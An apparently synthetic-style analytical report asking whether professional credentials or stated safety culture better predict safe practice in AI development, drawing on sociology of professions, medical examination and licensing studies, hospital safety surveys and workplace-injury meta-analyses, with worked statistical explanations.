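# Do Professional Credentials or Stated Safety Culture Better Predict Safe Practice in AI Development?

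## What is being compared and what it means to predict

People use professional credentials and safety culture to judge whether an organisation will do dangerous work safely. A credential is formal proof that a person holds a qualification, such as a licence, certificate, degree or completed training. Safety culture is a looser term for the importance an organisation and its members attach to preventing harm. Medicine, aviation and nuclear power have used both for decades. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same scrutiny, especially frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models.

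An insurer, a government buyer or an engineer with a job offer often has to judge a developer before any harm has occurred, when there is no accident record to consult. They can look at who does the work and what powers those people have, or at what the company and its staff say about safety. How much weight each deserves depends on how well it predicts safe practice, meaning what people do to prevent harm, judged by conduct and outcomes rather than statements. Credentials and stated culture each have several parts, and some parts of each are likely to predict better than others.

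### What a credential contains

The strongest credential is a licence, which is legal permission that a person must have to do the work and that an authority can withdraw. Certification is voluntary, and people without it may do the same work.

A credential can affect safety in four ways. An entry examination keeps out people who cannot pass it. Training changes what people know and can do. Discipline gives them something to lose if they behave badly, but only where somebody can take the credential away. Formal authority gives a qualified person the recognised power to approve, refuse or stop work. Two engineers may hold the same degree, so a count of degrees would treat them as equal, even though one has to sign before a product ships and the other can only send a memo raising concerns.

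Sociologists disagree about what professions are for, and each main account has a different implication for how far an outsider should trust a credential.

In *Theory and the Professions*, the American sociologist Eliot Freidson (1989) centres his account on self-regulation. He defines a profession as an occupation that controls its own recruitment, training and work, and whose members alone may supervise and evaluate one another. The usual justification is that the knowledge is too specialised for lay people to judge, so the public must rely on the members' dedication and mutual discipline. Freidson did not think the public could rely on these, and wrote that the claims of professions are "rarely, if ever, matched by their actual performance". If professions lived up to their claims, a credential would be an excellent safety signal, because it would carry selection, ethical training and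 enforcement. Freidson also noted that researchers knew a fair amount about professional associations and schools but much less about professionals' daily work, which alone could justify their privileges. *Theories at the Crossroads* recounts a similar complaint by Roth, who argued in 1974 that many of the supposed attributes of professions were unproven claims for control and autonomy.

Freidson also argued that professionals who serve many scattered clients can mostly decide how to work, but that clients who are few, sophisticated and powerful "call many of the shots". Most engineers serve organisations, and an engineer on a company's payroll has in effect one client. On this reasoning, formal authority is the part of a credential that an engineer in a large company is most likely to lack.

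Magali Sarfatti Larson gave a more suspicious account in her 1977 book *The Rise of Professionalism*, which described professions as projects to close a market. Organisers tied desirable jobs to long formal education, and the state protected the arrangement. In *Professions Today* (2018), Larson still holds that these protected markets tended towards monopoly, since recruits would not otherwise have taken the harder path. She also cites Matthew Ramsey's comparative work on medical monopoly, which showed that a strong state could grant a profession its privileges before the profession had demonstrated any technical superiority. A licence may then prove little more than that its holder met the entry requirements. But market closure does not rule out safer work. Larson says professional organisations aim to increase "trustworthiness among strangers", a phrase she borrows. She concedes that her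 book did not focus on what professionals do, and her theory of why credentials exist leaves open whether they protect anybody.

Abbott argues in *The System of Professions* (1988) that the study of professions should focus on how occupations compete for jurisdiction, or control over a field of work. A later review, also titled *The system of professions*, quotes his view that only professions use abstract knowledge "to annex new areas". Blok (2020), in *On Comparative Methodologies, or, How Professional Ecologies Vary*, describes a range of settlements to these contests, from full control by one group to the subordination of one group to another. In his Danish cases, doctors still largely stand above nurses in preventing lifestyle diseases, whereas engineers and landscape architects depend on each other as near equals in adapting cities to heavier rain. A credential's value as a signal therefore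 depends on whether its holders control the decision at issue. AI development is a young field with no licence of its own, and no occupation has won control of it, so a doctorate there shows ability but gives its holder no right to decide anything.

Together, these accounts give some reason to expect selection and training to predict competence, but rather less reason to expect them to predict restraint when safety requires sacrifices. Discipline and formal authority look more promising as predictors of restraint, but an outsider has to check separately that they are present.

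### Statements, perceptions and conduct

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used it in its summary of the post-accident review. J. N. Sorensen's *Safety Culture* (2002), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) survey written for the commission's advisers, quotes the group's conclusions at length. The group wanted better training, with simulators that could reproduce severe accidents. It also wanted audits from inside and outside the operating company, and staff who were always aware of the possible consequences of departing from procedure. Its "vital conclusion" was that one senior member of the operating staff should have complete authority and responsibility for the plant's safety. The group that coined the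 term therefore asked for culture, qualifications and formal authority together.

The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) then defined safety culture as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that gives nuclear safety issues overriding priority and "the attention warranted by their significance". The IAEA's 2016 wording, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), extends the definition from nuclear plants to protection and safety in general. The breadth of the idea drew criticism. Sorensen found that the term, as used in the group's 1988 principles, was hard to tell apart from every other good practice that contributes to safety, and that its precise contribution was unknown.

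The advisory group was also aware that attitudes are intangible, so anyone assessing them needs tangible evidence. In its 1991 document, the group predicted how organisations would react to its list of virtues: "All will say: 'But this is what we do already'". The problem is easiest to see if one separates the three things that people call safety culture.

Stated safety culture is the values and promises about safety that an organisation or its members express. The IAEA, for example, asks nuclear operators for a written policy that clearly puts safety before production targets and project schedules. Such a policy can be sincere and useful, but it takes very little effort to write.

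Safety climate is what employees report, usually in a survey, about how much priority safety really gets at work. The idea goes back to Dov Zohar, who in 1980 built a 40-item questionnaire and tried it in 20 industrial organisations in Israel. Workers in the same company tended to agree with one another, and a company's safety climate correlated with safety inspectors' judgements of how effective its safety programme was. Workers' perceptions of management's attitude to safety and of the place of safety in ordinary production mattered most. The result was encouraging but limited, because it compared safety climate with inspectors' opinions rather than with injury counts.

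Surveys blur the line between stated values and safety climate. A worker who ticks "safety is important to me" is stating a value, while one who ticks "my supervisor tells us to skip checks when we are behind" is describing the workplace, and only the second answer measures climate. Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, treat climate as the visible surface of a deeper culture of assumptions and values, and they observe that many studies of "safety culture" in fact use climate questionnaires. They cite earlier reviews that found more than fifty different variables in such questionnaires. Most of the statistics that people quote in favour of safety culture therefore concern employees' perceptions, and separate evidence is needed to show that a company's published pledges predict safe practice.

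The third thing is conduct, which the other two are supposed to predict. Zohar (2016), in *Measuring and Improving Safety Climate in Different Industries*, cites a study of 413 high-risk workgroups in which 66% of observable behaviours, and only 19% of daily discussions, were safety-oriented by the companies' own rules. About a third of observable behaviours therefore fell short of rules the companies already had. The organisational theorist Edgar Schein, in a passage quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, advises investigators to look for conflicts between an organisation's espoused values and its overt behaviour, and then to find out what drives the behaviour.

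### What a correlation is worth to an outsider

Comparing credentials with culture requires a common measure of how well each predicts safe practice. Researchers mostly use the correlation, r, a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures move together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Correlations between good safety climate and accidents are normally negative, because a better climate goes with fewer accidents. In this report, higher scores are better for both the predictor and the outcome, so a useful predictor has a positive r.

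Suppose that an insurer surveys 200 factories and a year later ranks them by safety record, and that the correlation between survey and record is 0.3. Of the 100 factories in the lower half of the survey, how many end up in the worse half on safety? If both measures follow a normal distribution, the share is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

which for r = 0.3 comes to about 60%. Chance alone would give 50%.

The formula rests on a short piece of geometry. Put both measures on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and write the outcome as Y = rX + √(1 − r²)Z, where X is the survey score and Z stands for luck and everything else that the survey misses. Plotted against each other, X and Z form a round cloud, so the share of factories in any wedge from the centre depends only on the wedge's angle. Factories below average on both X and Y fill a wedge of π/2 + arcsin(r) radians. All the factories below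 average on X fill π radians. Dividing one by the other gives the formula, and the same sum for other correlations gives these figures:

| Correlation (r) | Share of the lower-scoring half that also falls in the worse half on outcomes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

An insurer with 200 clients can make money from 60% accuracy. Someone judging a single company would be wrong four times in ten, and should treat the survey as one clue among several. The square of r gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other, which is 9% for r = 0.3.

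The year's delay in the example also matters. Predictive validity is how well a measure forecasts a later outcome. A correlation between a survey and accidents in the same year does not establish it, because the accidents may have come first and influenced the answers. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, therefore compared survey scores at American nuclear plants with performance at the time and a year later. They also describe a five-year study by Neal and Griffin in which safety behaviour predicted the next year's accident rate and safety climate did not. Neal and Griffin's explanation was that climate affects accidents indirectly, by shaping motivation, which in turn shapes behaviour, and that a forecast weakens at every link. By the same reasoning, a company's public statements would be at least one link further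 from accidents.

Serious accidents in an industry such as nuclear power are so rare, as Morrow and colleagues note, that analysts have to rely on less serious, more frequent events. This gives them enough data, but they have to assume that small failures and disasters have common causes.

### When everyone has the licence, or no one does

A predictor can separate organisations only if they differ on it. When nearly everyone in a study has the same value, the correlation shrinks even though the underlying relationship has not changed. Statisticians call this range restriction. Let r be the correlation in the full population, and let u be the spread of the predictor in the restricted group divided by its spread in the full population. The correlation in the restricted group is then

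r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

When both variables are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the predictor contributes a standard deviation of r to the outcome, and everything else contributes a variance of 1 − r². Reducing the predictor's standard deviation to u reduces its contribution to ru and leaves the rest unchanged. The new correlation is ru divided by the outcome's new standard deviation. The formula assumes that a one-unit increase in the predictor goes with the same average change in the outcome in both groups, which may not hold if, for example, the few people without a credential are unusual in other ways.

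With r = 0.5 and u = 0.3, r' is about 0.17, so a fairly strong predictor becomes a weak one. That much restriction is common for a credential. If half the workers in an occupation hold a certificate, the standard deviation of holding it is 0.5. If 98% hold it, the standard deviation is 0.14, which makes u equal to 0.28. If everyone holds it, u is 0 and the certificate can't predict any differences between workers.

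An outsider can't use a licence to judge which of two companies is safer if every practitioner holds it, or if nobody does, as in AI development. Finer differences may remain, such as examination scores among people who all passed, or how much authority different companies give to similarly qualified staff.

The same arithmetic applies to stated safety culture. If every company in an industry declares that safety comes first, the declaration cannot be used to rank them. In statistical terms, this is what the advisory group's "this is what we do already" means. An outsider would have to compare the statements on something that does vary, such as how specific a promise is or whether anyone could catch the company breaking it.

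### Predicting and causing

Something can predict safe practice without causing it, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a country introduces a licensing examination that makes every practitioner somewhat more careful. Once the law is in force, all practitioners hold the licence, so holding it cannot predict which of them are safer, even though the country is safer than before. To detect the effect, a researcher would have to compare the years before and after the law, or places with and without it.

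A survey score can also predict safety without causing it. A profitable company may have contented staff who give high marks in a safety survey, and it may also have the money to maintain its equipment. The scores then predict the safety record, although the money for maintenance improves it. The safety record can in turn affect the scores, as when a bad accident lowers the next round. *Leading and lagging* (Payne et al., 2010) addressed this problem by examining safety climate among chemical-processing workers both as a leading indicator, which comes before incidents, and as a lagging one, which follows them.

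The evidence needed depends on the decision. An insurer or a job-seeker only needs an indicator that predicts safe practice, whatever the reason it does. A legislator considering whether to license AI engineers, or to require companies to publish safety commitments, needs to know whether the requirement would change conduct. Turning an indicator into a requirement also adds a risk, because companies then have a reason to improve the indicator directly. For example, managers whose bonuses depend on a safety climate survey can coach their staff on the answers, which may raise the score without changing the work.

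## Medicine: examinations, licences and hospital safety surveys

The best-documented evidence on credentials comes from medicine. Doctors sit graded examinations, states license them, and official records show how many of their patients die. Many hospitals also survey their staff about safety, so medicine has evidence on both predictors, though mostly from separate studies.

### Examination scores and patient deaths

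After medical school, American doctors train under supervision in a residency. Supervisors rate each resident's progress on "milestones", which cover medical knowledge, communication, professionalism and other skills. Doctors who train in internal medicine can then take a certification examination set by the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM). One might expect the supervisors to be better judges than the examiners, because they have watched the doctor at work rather than seen only answers to questions.

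*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) found that they were not for patient deaths. The study followed 6,898 hospitalists, doctors who treat patients during hospital stays, after they finished training between 2016 and 2018. It covered 455,120 hospital stays from 2017 to 2019. All the patients had Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, and their median age was 79. The study compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for patients' characteristics, doctors' years of experience and the calendar year.

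| Outcome | Average rate | Top quarter of examination scores against bottom quarter | High supervisors' rating against low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days | 3.5% | 8.0% lower | No clear difference |
| Readmission within 7 days | 5.6% | 9.3% lower | No clear difference |
| Death within 30 days | 8.8% | 3.5% lower | No clear difference |
| Readmission within 30 days | 16.6% | No clear difference | No clear difference |

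The differences in the third column are relative. An 8.0% reduction in a 7-day death rate of 3.5% means about 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The 30-day difference is also about 3 per 1,000, so the gap seems to open in the first week and then stay the same. The 95% confidence interval for the 7-day result runs from a 3.1% to a 13.0% reduction, so the effect could be much smaller or larger. For supervisors' overall ratings, the interval runs from a 5.2% reduction to a 10.6% increase, so a small benefit is possible, but one as large as the examination's 8% looks unlikely.

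Comparing doctors within the same hospital makes the result more convincing. Well-run hospitals may attract high scorers, in which case a difference between high and low scorers across hospitals would partly reflect staffing, equipment or safety culture. The study is still observational, and high scorers may differ in other ways, such as diligence, but this matters little if the scores are used only for prediction.

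A hospital could learn almost nothing about one doctor's future death count from the score. Each doctor in the study handled an average of 66 hospital stays, of which two or three would end in death within a week. The expected difference between a top-quarter and a bottom-quarter doctor is about 0.2 deaths, while chance typically moves a doctor's count up or down by about 1.5. If scores follow a normal distribution, the correlation between a doctor's score and death rate is roughly 0.05. About 52% of low scorers would then fall in the worse half on deaths, against 50% by chance. A health system with 100,000 patients, however, could expect about 280 fewer deaths in the first week if top-quarter rather than bottom-quarter doctors treated them, provided that the scores reflect something the doctors do.

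ABIM, the examining board, has a stake in these findings. In *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), it told readers they could "draw a straight line" from good examination results to good patient outcomes, which is a rather strong claim for a difference of 3 deaths per 1,000. ABIM has since reported a study of more than 4,000 hospitalists who took its newer assessment, which doctors complete in quarterly instalments. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter again had a 7-day death rate 8% lower than patients of those in the bottom quarter. But the patients were treated in the two years before their doctors took the assessment, so the study supports the association without showing that the newer scores predict later outcomes.

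Supervisors' ratings do predict some outcomes. A 2025 study, *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, found that ratings of professionalism and communication predicted how patients rated those doctors in their first year of independent work. Supervisors seem able to judge how a doctor behaves towards patients, but that is a different skill from diagnosing them correctly. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance*, a review of licensing examinations, is consistent with this distinction. It reported that in family medicine, early examination scores predicted later examination scores but had no correlation with milestone ratings. Bruce Landon, one of Gray's co-authors, and his colleagues told Medical Xpress (2024) that the ratings may still help the people who run training programmes assess a trainee's progress.

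Even doctors with high exam scores often omit recommended care. The 2013 review *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* describes a study in which patients of top-quarter doctors were 17% more likely to receive all three recommended checks for diabetes. Doctors with very high scores, above 600, met all three standards only 40% of the time. They presumably knew about the checks, so most of the shortfall must have had other causes, such as lack of time, clinic organisation or patients who did not turn up.

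Experience also matters, and neither a licence nor an old examination score measures it. Cardiovascular Business' *Patients under care of 1st-year hospitalists face higher 30-day, in-hospital mortality rates* reports that 10.5% of first-year hospitalists' patients died within 30 days, compared with 9.97% for second-year hospitalists. That difference, about 5 deaths per 1,000 patients, is larger than the difference between top and bottom scorers. However, the two studies covered different patients, and the researchers said inexperience might not fully explain the gap. Further years of experience made no significant difference.

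### Licensing midwives

All the doctors in Gray's study had completed their training, so the study can't show what would happen if anybody were free to practise. That requires evidence from a time when a licence was new. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 US states began to require licences for midwives.

Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, used the fact that states did this in different years. Most women then gave birth at home with a single attendant, either a doctor or a midwife, who had sole responsibility for the mother and child. A death therefore pointed back to one person's work in a way that a death in a modern hospital seldom does. The researchers estimated an equation which, in simplified form, is

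ln(M) = β × L + state effect + year effect + controls

Here M is the number of maternal deaths per 100,000 live births in a given state and year, and L is 1 if the state required a licence and 0 if it did not. The state effect accounts for lasting differences, such as a poorer population, and the year effect accounts for anything that changed across the whole country. β then measures the change in deaths once a state began licensing, relative to states that changed nothing at the time. The simplest version of the model gave β = −0.076. Since e^−0.076 is about 0.927, licensing was associated with a 7.3% fall in maternal deaths, or about 47 fewer deaths per 100,000 births at the average rate of the period. Other versions, including one that let each state follow its own trend, gave almost the same estimate.

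Midwives attended only about 40% of births before the First World War. If the whole improvement occurred among their patients and their share of births did not change, deaths among those patients fell by about 18%.

Anderson and colleagues tested whether maternal deaths fell because states that licensed midwives were also improving hygiene in other ways. General improvements in hygiene should also have reduced deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth, which midwives could not have influenced, but those deaths did not fall. Maternal deaths also showed no sign of falling before the laws came in. Doctors and midwives could have escaped blame by recording maternal deaths under another cause, but deaths from the most likely substitutes, such as kidney inflammation and peritonitis, did not rise.

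The requirements for a licence seem to have mattered less than one might expect. Eight of the states with usable data granted a licence after basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. In Mississippi, for example, officials judged applicants on character, cleanliness, intelligence and their reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases. Even these undemanding laws were associated with a fall of about 5%. States that required an examination did no better. States that required graduation from a midwifery school may have done better, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell.

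These results suggest that much of the benefit came from a few simple rules. Puerperal fever, an infection of the reproductive tract, caused nearly half of maternal deaths at the start of the century. Instructors taught midwives to keep clean, to intervene as little as possible and to recognise danger signs that called for a doctor. Several states banned licensed midwives from using forceps or giving drugs. The effect also looked larger in cities, where by many accounts officials enforced the laws more strictly. This fits the view that licences work partly through discipline.

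Doctors had campaigned for these laws, and some wanted to abolish midwifery. This looks much like the market closure that Larson described, yet fewer mothers died. Most states licensed doctors by 1900, but studies from the time found higher death rates among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives. Doctors may have had harder cases, but they also overused forceps and carried infections from their other patients. Their longer training and higher status did not protect mothers from bad practice that the profession accepted.

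### Licensing home repairs

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) found much less benefit from licensing. It used data on more than a million requests from an American website where customers post home-service jobs, such as painting or repairing air ducts, and professionals bid for them. The study examined whether customers pay attention to licences and whether stricter licensing laws lead to better service.

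To answer the first question, the researchers used a delay in the website's procedures. After a professional uploads proof of a licence, the website typically takes about six days to check it and show customers a badge. The professional is the same person before and after the badge appears, so any change in the chance of being hired should come from the badge. The researchers found no significant change, whereas a professional's first customer review raised the chance immediately. In a separate survey of people who had recently bought home services, fewer than 1% named the licence among their top three reasons for choosing somebody.

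To answer the second question, the researchers scored how strict each state's rules were for each occupation. Rules one standard deviation stricter than average resemble those for plumbers in Rhode Island, who must be at least 22, pass two examinations and have five years' experience. Prices were 3.2% higher where rules were one standard deviation stricter, but the stricter rules had no detectable effect on the share of customers who gave five stars or came back to the website for another job. Farronato and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2024.

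The studies made different comparisons, so they don't show that licences work for midwives and not for plumbers. Anderson and colleagues compared having a licensing law with having none. The strictness comparison for home services covered only states and occupations that already had some regulation, so it measured the effect of adding more. The first requirement may remove the worst practitioners and teach the most important precautions, so that later ones improve practice less. Anderson and colleagues also cite medical research that fits this pattern, in which US Air Force recruits who had grown up in the states with the strictest licensing of dentists had no healthier teeth than other recruits.

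The outcomes also differ. A customer can see that a wall is badly painted and say so in a review, so reviews can partly replace a licence. A woman in labour in 1910 could not see the bacteria on her midwife's hands, and a bad result might leave her unable to warn anyone. A licence adds more when customers can't judge the danger themselves. But star ratings also miss hidden dangers, which weakens the evidence on home services. Farronato and colleagues give the example of a roofer who ignores basic safety measures, which the customer may discover only when it is too late to write a review. Their study is good evidence that stricter rules don't make customers happier, but much weaker evidence about safety.

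### Hospital safety surveys

The two questionnaires hospitals most commonly use to measure safety climate are the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, developed by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), and the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire. The AHRQ survey has about 42 questions on 12 topics. For example, staff report whether they feel free to question people in authority and whether management's actions show that patient safety is a top priority. These questions are about conditions at work, and a hospital's published promises don't count towards the score.

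*The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* (Vikan, Haugen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 34 studies that compared safety culture survey scores with adverse events, meaning harm from care rather than from the illness. In 26 of them (76%), better scores went with fewer adverse events. This count gives a study of a few wards the same weight as a study of hundreds of hospitals, and it doesn't measure how strong the association is. The review also cites a 2013 analysis that pooled ten studies and found no significant association.

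Counting studies in this way can also make weak evidence look strong. One of the 34 covered 37 nursing units in nine hospitals and recorded three outcomes. A survey with 12 topics and three outcomes allows 36 comparisons, of which nearly two should be significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone. A study that reports one or two significant links may therefore have found very little. Another study reported correlations as high as 0.96 between survey topics and infections after bowel surgery, but it covered only seven hospitals, which is too few to put much trust in such a figure.

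Alanazi, Sim and Lapkin (2021), in *Systematic review*, found nine studies of nurses' safety attitudes, some of which also appear in the larger review, and judged them too different to combine into one estimate. In the largest, which covered 600 American hospitals, 27,009 nurses and 852,974 patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 8% lower where the safety culture was stronger. In the study of 37 units, a unit's overall safety culture correlated at 0.34 with its record on pressure sores, and teamwork at 0.32 with its record on falls. With so few units, the true figures could lie anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.6. The review's table also lists "correlations" of −1.51 and −1.27 for another study. No correlation can go below −1, so these must be some other statistic, and figures from such tables should be quoted with care.

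The answer depends partly on how researchers measure harm. In four of the nine studies, the same nurses filled in the safety survey and estimated how often patients came to harm. A nurse who is unhappy with the hospital may rate it poorly on both. One of these studies, from Canada, found that the odds of medication errors were 64% lower where nurses rated the safety culture more highly. The 8% difference in the study of 600 hospitals came from coded medical records. Nurses' feelings about their hospitals could well explain part of the gap between the two results, though the studies also measured different harms. Surveys of staff injuries have a similar weakness. In *Enhancing hospital safety*, Aghaei, Askaripoor and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.18 between safety climate and a better accident record among 343 Iranian hospital employees, who reported both the climate and their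 own accidents over the previous year.

Incident reports have the opposite problem, because staff who trust their managers are more willing to report mistakes, which can make a good unit look dangerous. In the study of 37 units, those with stronger management support for safety tended to report more falls. Better support may have led nurses to report a larger share of falls, but with 36 possible comparisons, the correlation may also have arisen by chance.

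Having reviewers read patients' charts avoids both problems, and the studies that did this had mixed results. Vikan and colleagues describe a study of 22 hospitals in which surgeons' and nurses' safety survey scores predicted complications among 24,117 surgical patients. A larger study, of 52 hospitals and 57,880 patients, found no link between overall safety climate and either deaths or complications, but it did find fewer complications where staff reported good communication and collaboration with doctors. In a third study, of 62 emergency units, safety climate was not associated with preventable harm, but units with a better climate caught more errors before they reached the patient.

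There is probably a modest relation between safety climate and patient harm, likely closer to the 8% than to the 64%. Questions about particular working habits, such as communication between nurses and doctors, may predict harm better than a general score.

### Comparing a score, a licence and a survey

Gray's study of examination scores and the study of 600 hospitals both report a figure of 8%, but the match is a coincidence. Gray's figure compares the top and bottom quarters of doctors. The hospital figure is the change in the odds of death for a given step up in a hospital's survey score, and a different choice of step would have given a different number.

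Correlations are no easier to compare, because surveys describe wards or hospitals and examination scores describe individuals. A hospital's death rate is based on thousands of patients, so luck largely cancels out, but each doctor in Gray's study had only 66. If each doctor had treated 6,600 patients, with the same 8% difference between top and bottom scorers and nothing else distinguishing the doctors, the correlation between score and death rate would rise from 0.05 to about 0.44, even though the examination would be no better. Correlations of 0.3 for a ward survey and 0.05 for a doctor's score therefore do not show that safety climate is the stronger predictor.

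The evidence for the examination is also stronger in two other ways. Doctors took it around the end of their training, before they treated the patients studied, so the research tested whether scores predicted later outcomes. All nine studies in Alanazi's review were cross-sectional, measuring safety climate and harm at about the same time, so none tested whether climate predicted later harm. Gray and colleagues also compared doctors within the same hospital, which largely rules out hospital culture as the explanation. Studies that compare hospitals can't easily separate the effect of safety climate from the effects of better staffing, more money or more capable doctors.

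The evidence for scores does not carry over to licences. A score is graded and a licence is a threshold, so converting the one into the other throws information away. If a score follows a normal distribution and has a correlation of r with some outcome, then simply knowing who passed has a correlation of

r × φ(z) / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of candidates who pass, z is the pass mark in standard deviations from the average, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. The numerator is r times the covariance between passing and the score, and the denominator is the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail result. When half the candidates pass, the result keeps 80% of the score's correlation. When 90% pass it keeps 58%, and when 99% pass it keeps only 27%. Once the law bars those who failed, range restriction reduces even that to zero, and a patient can't use the licence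 to choose between two doctors.

Medical credentials are informative partly because medicine has features that many other fields lack. Doctors broadly agree on how to treat common illnesses, so examiners can tell right answers from wrong ones. The questions are also close to the work. A surviving Wisconsin midwifery examination, for example, asked applicants how to tell whether the baby's position was normal and what the symptoms of kidney trouble were in a pregnant woman. Finally, deaths are frequent and well recorded enough for researchers to check whether high scorers' patients die less often. Without that check, a profession can keep testing people on the wrong things, as obstetrics did while its practitioners trusted forceps. AI development has little of this agreement, job-related testing or outcome data so far.

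Even in medicine, the evidence is mostly about competence. A high examination score suggests that a doctor will recognise a dangerous illness in time, but it is not evidence of whether the doctor would close an understaffed ward against managers' wishes, or whether the hospital gives doctors the authority to do so.

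## Workplace injuries: knowledge and training against safety climate

Research on ordinary workplaces, such as factories, mines and building sites, comes closer than medical research to comparing the two predictors directly. It relates both workers' knowledge and their views of their workplace to the same outcomes. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis of 90 studies that measured one or both predictors. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving larger studies more weight.

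### Predicting behaviour and predicting injuries

The individual predictors were safety knowledge, such as knowing how to handle a hazardous chemical, and safety motivation, a worker's willingness to make an effort to work safely. The workplace predictor was safety climate, which the studies measured in two ways. Some compared each worker's view of the workplace with that worker's own behaviour or injuries. Others combined the views of a team or whole organisation and compared them with the group's record.

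Christian and colleagues corrected the correlations for measurement error. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that is not random error. If both measures have a reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.4 becomes 0.5. The corrected figure better estimates how closely knowledge and behaviour are related, but an insurer has to use the questionnaire with its errors, so the observed figure is the better guide to a survey's practical value. The table gives both figures. As before, a positive number means that a better score goes with a better outcome.

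| Predictor | Safe behaviour: corrected (observed) | Fewer accidents and injuries: corrected (observed) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge | 0.61 (0.47) | 0.11 (0.07) |
| Safety motivation | 0.57 (0.50) | 0.20 (0.16) |
| Safety climate, individual workers | 0.49 (0.39) | 0.14 (0.11) |
| Safety climate, groups | 0.51 (0.43) | 0.39 (0.34) |

Knowledge has the strongest relationship with safe behaviour, but only by a small margin. Its 95% confidence interval (0.50 to 0.72) overlaps with that of group climate (0.36 to 0.66), so the order could easily be different. Climate seems to predict voluntary behaviour, such as helping colleagues or raising concerns, slightly better than it predicts compliance with rules, while knowledge predicts both about equally well.

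Group climate is clearly the strongest predictor of accidents and injuries in the table. The figure for knowledge comes from only three samples with 461 workers in total, and its interval runs from −0.12 to 0.33, so knowledge could be anything from a useless predictor to a moderately useful one.

The 0.39 for climate describes groups and the 0.11 for knowledge describes individuals, so comparing them does not show that the workplace matters more than the worker. When both predictors describe individuals, the figures are nearly equal, at 0.14 for climate and 0.11 for knowledge. Christian and colleagues did not have enough studies to calculate a figure for the average knowledge of a group.

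Chance accounts for most of the differences between individual workers' injury records, as it does for individual doctors' death rates. Suppose that workers have on average a 5% chance of injury each year, and that the true risk varies between workplaces with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Even workers' exact true risks would then have a correlation of only about 0.09 with individual injuries. For teams of 50 whose members share the same risk, the correlation between true risk and the team's injury count would be about 0.53. Much of the difference between 0.14 and 0.39 could therefore come from averaging. Christian and colleagues prefer the explanation that perceptions shared by a whole group are more likely to reflect something real and to influence its members. Both explanations may be right.

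Three studies of 129 groups looked at whether organisations had personnel practices for safety, including selection, training and rewards. Groups with these practices tended to have fewer accidents. The correlation was 0.46, slightly stronger than for group climate as a whole, though the intervals overlap. Christian and colleagues treat these practices as one aspect of climate, so some of climate's apparent predictive power may come from how well employers choose and train their staff.

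### How climate may work through knowledge

Knowledge and safety climate can work together. In the model that Christian and colleagues tested, a good climate gives workers more knowledge, through training, meetings and conversations on the job, and makes them more willing to work safely. Motivated workers then learn more. Knowledge and motivation lead to safer behaviour, which leads to fewer accidents.

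Statisticians estimate the strength of each step in such a model in standard deviations, then multiply the estimates along the chain. A safety climate one standard deviation better goes with behaviour 0.33 standard deviations safer, and behaviour one standard deviation safer goes with an accident record 0.31 standard deviations better. The effect of climate on accidents is therefore 0.33 × 0.31, or about 0.10. For knowledge, it is 0.41 × 0.31, or about 0.13.

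The model is probably incomplete, since it implies a correlation of about 0.34 between climate and behaviour, whereas the pooled studies found 0.49. If it were complete, an outsider who could measure workers' knowledge and motivation would learn nothing more about their behaviour from a climate survey. But climate may also affect behaviour in other ways. For example, a worker may know the safe method and want to use it but lack the time or equipment, and a climate survey can pick this up.

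The model is also weak evidence about causes. Christian and colleagues added the step from motivation to knowledge after their first version fitted the data poorly, and only 12 of the 90 studies followed workplaces over time. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) compared survey scores with actual safety behaviour and found links between the two, but concluded that the path from climate through behaviour to accidents is less clear-cut than people often assume.

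### Who answered the questions

The correlations with behaviour are much higher than those with injuries. One possible reason is that the same person often answers both sets of questions, as in the studies where nurses rated both safety culture and patient harm. Workers who like to think of themselves as careful may rate themselves highly on both knowledge and behaviour.

The figure for knowledge is especially open to this objection. In eight of the nine samples behind the 0.61, workers reported both their own knowledge and their own behaviour. The ninth, a study of about 130 hazardous-waste workers, used records to measure knowledge and supervisors' ratings to measure behaviour. The 0.61 is therefore weak evidence about credentials, since licensing examinations exist because applicants' own opinions of what they know are not good enough. None of these figures shows that workers with certificates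 behave more safely than workers without them.

Self-report may have distorted the figures for climate less. If it inflated them, climate should correlate more strongly with the injuries workers report than with those in official records. Christian and colleagues found the opposite for groups, with a correlation of 0.42 for medical and regulators' records and 0.21 for self-reported injuries. The second figure comes from only two studies, covering 63 groups, and the difference was not significant, but the result does not support the idea that self-reports exaggerate the link between climate and injuries. Comparable evidence on behaviour is scarce because most studies of individual workers asked them how they behaved.

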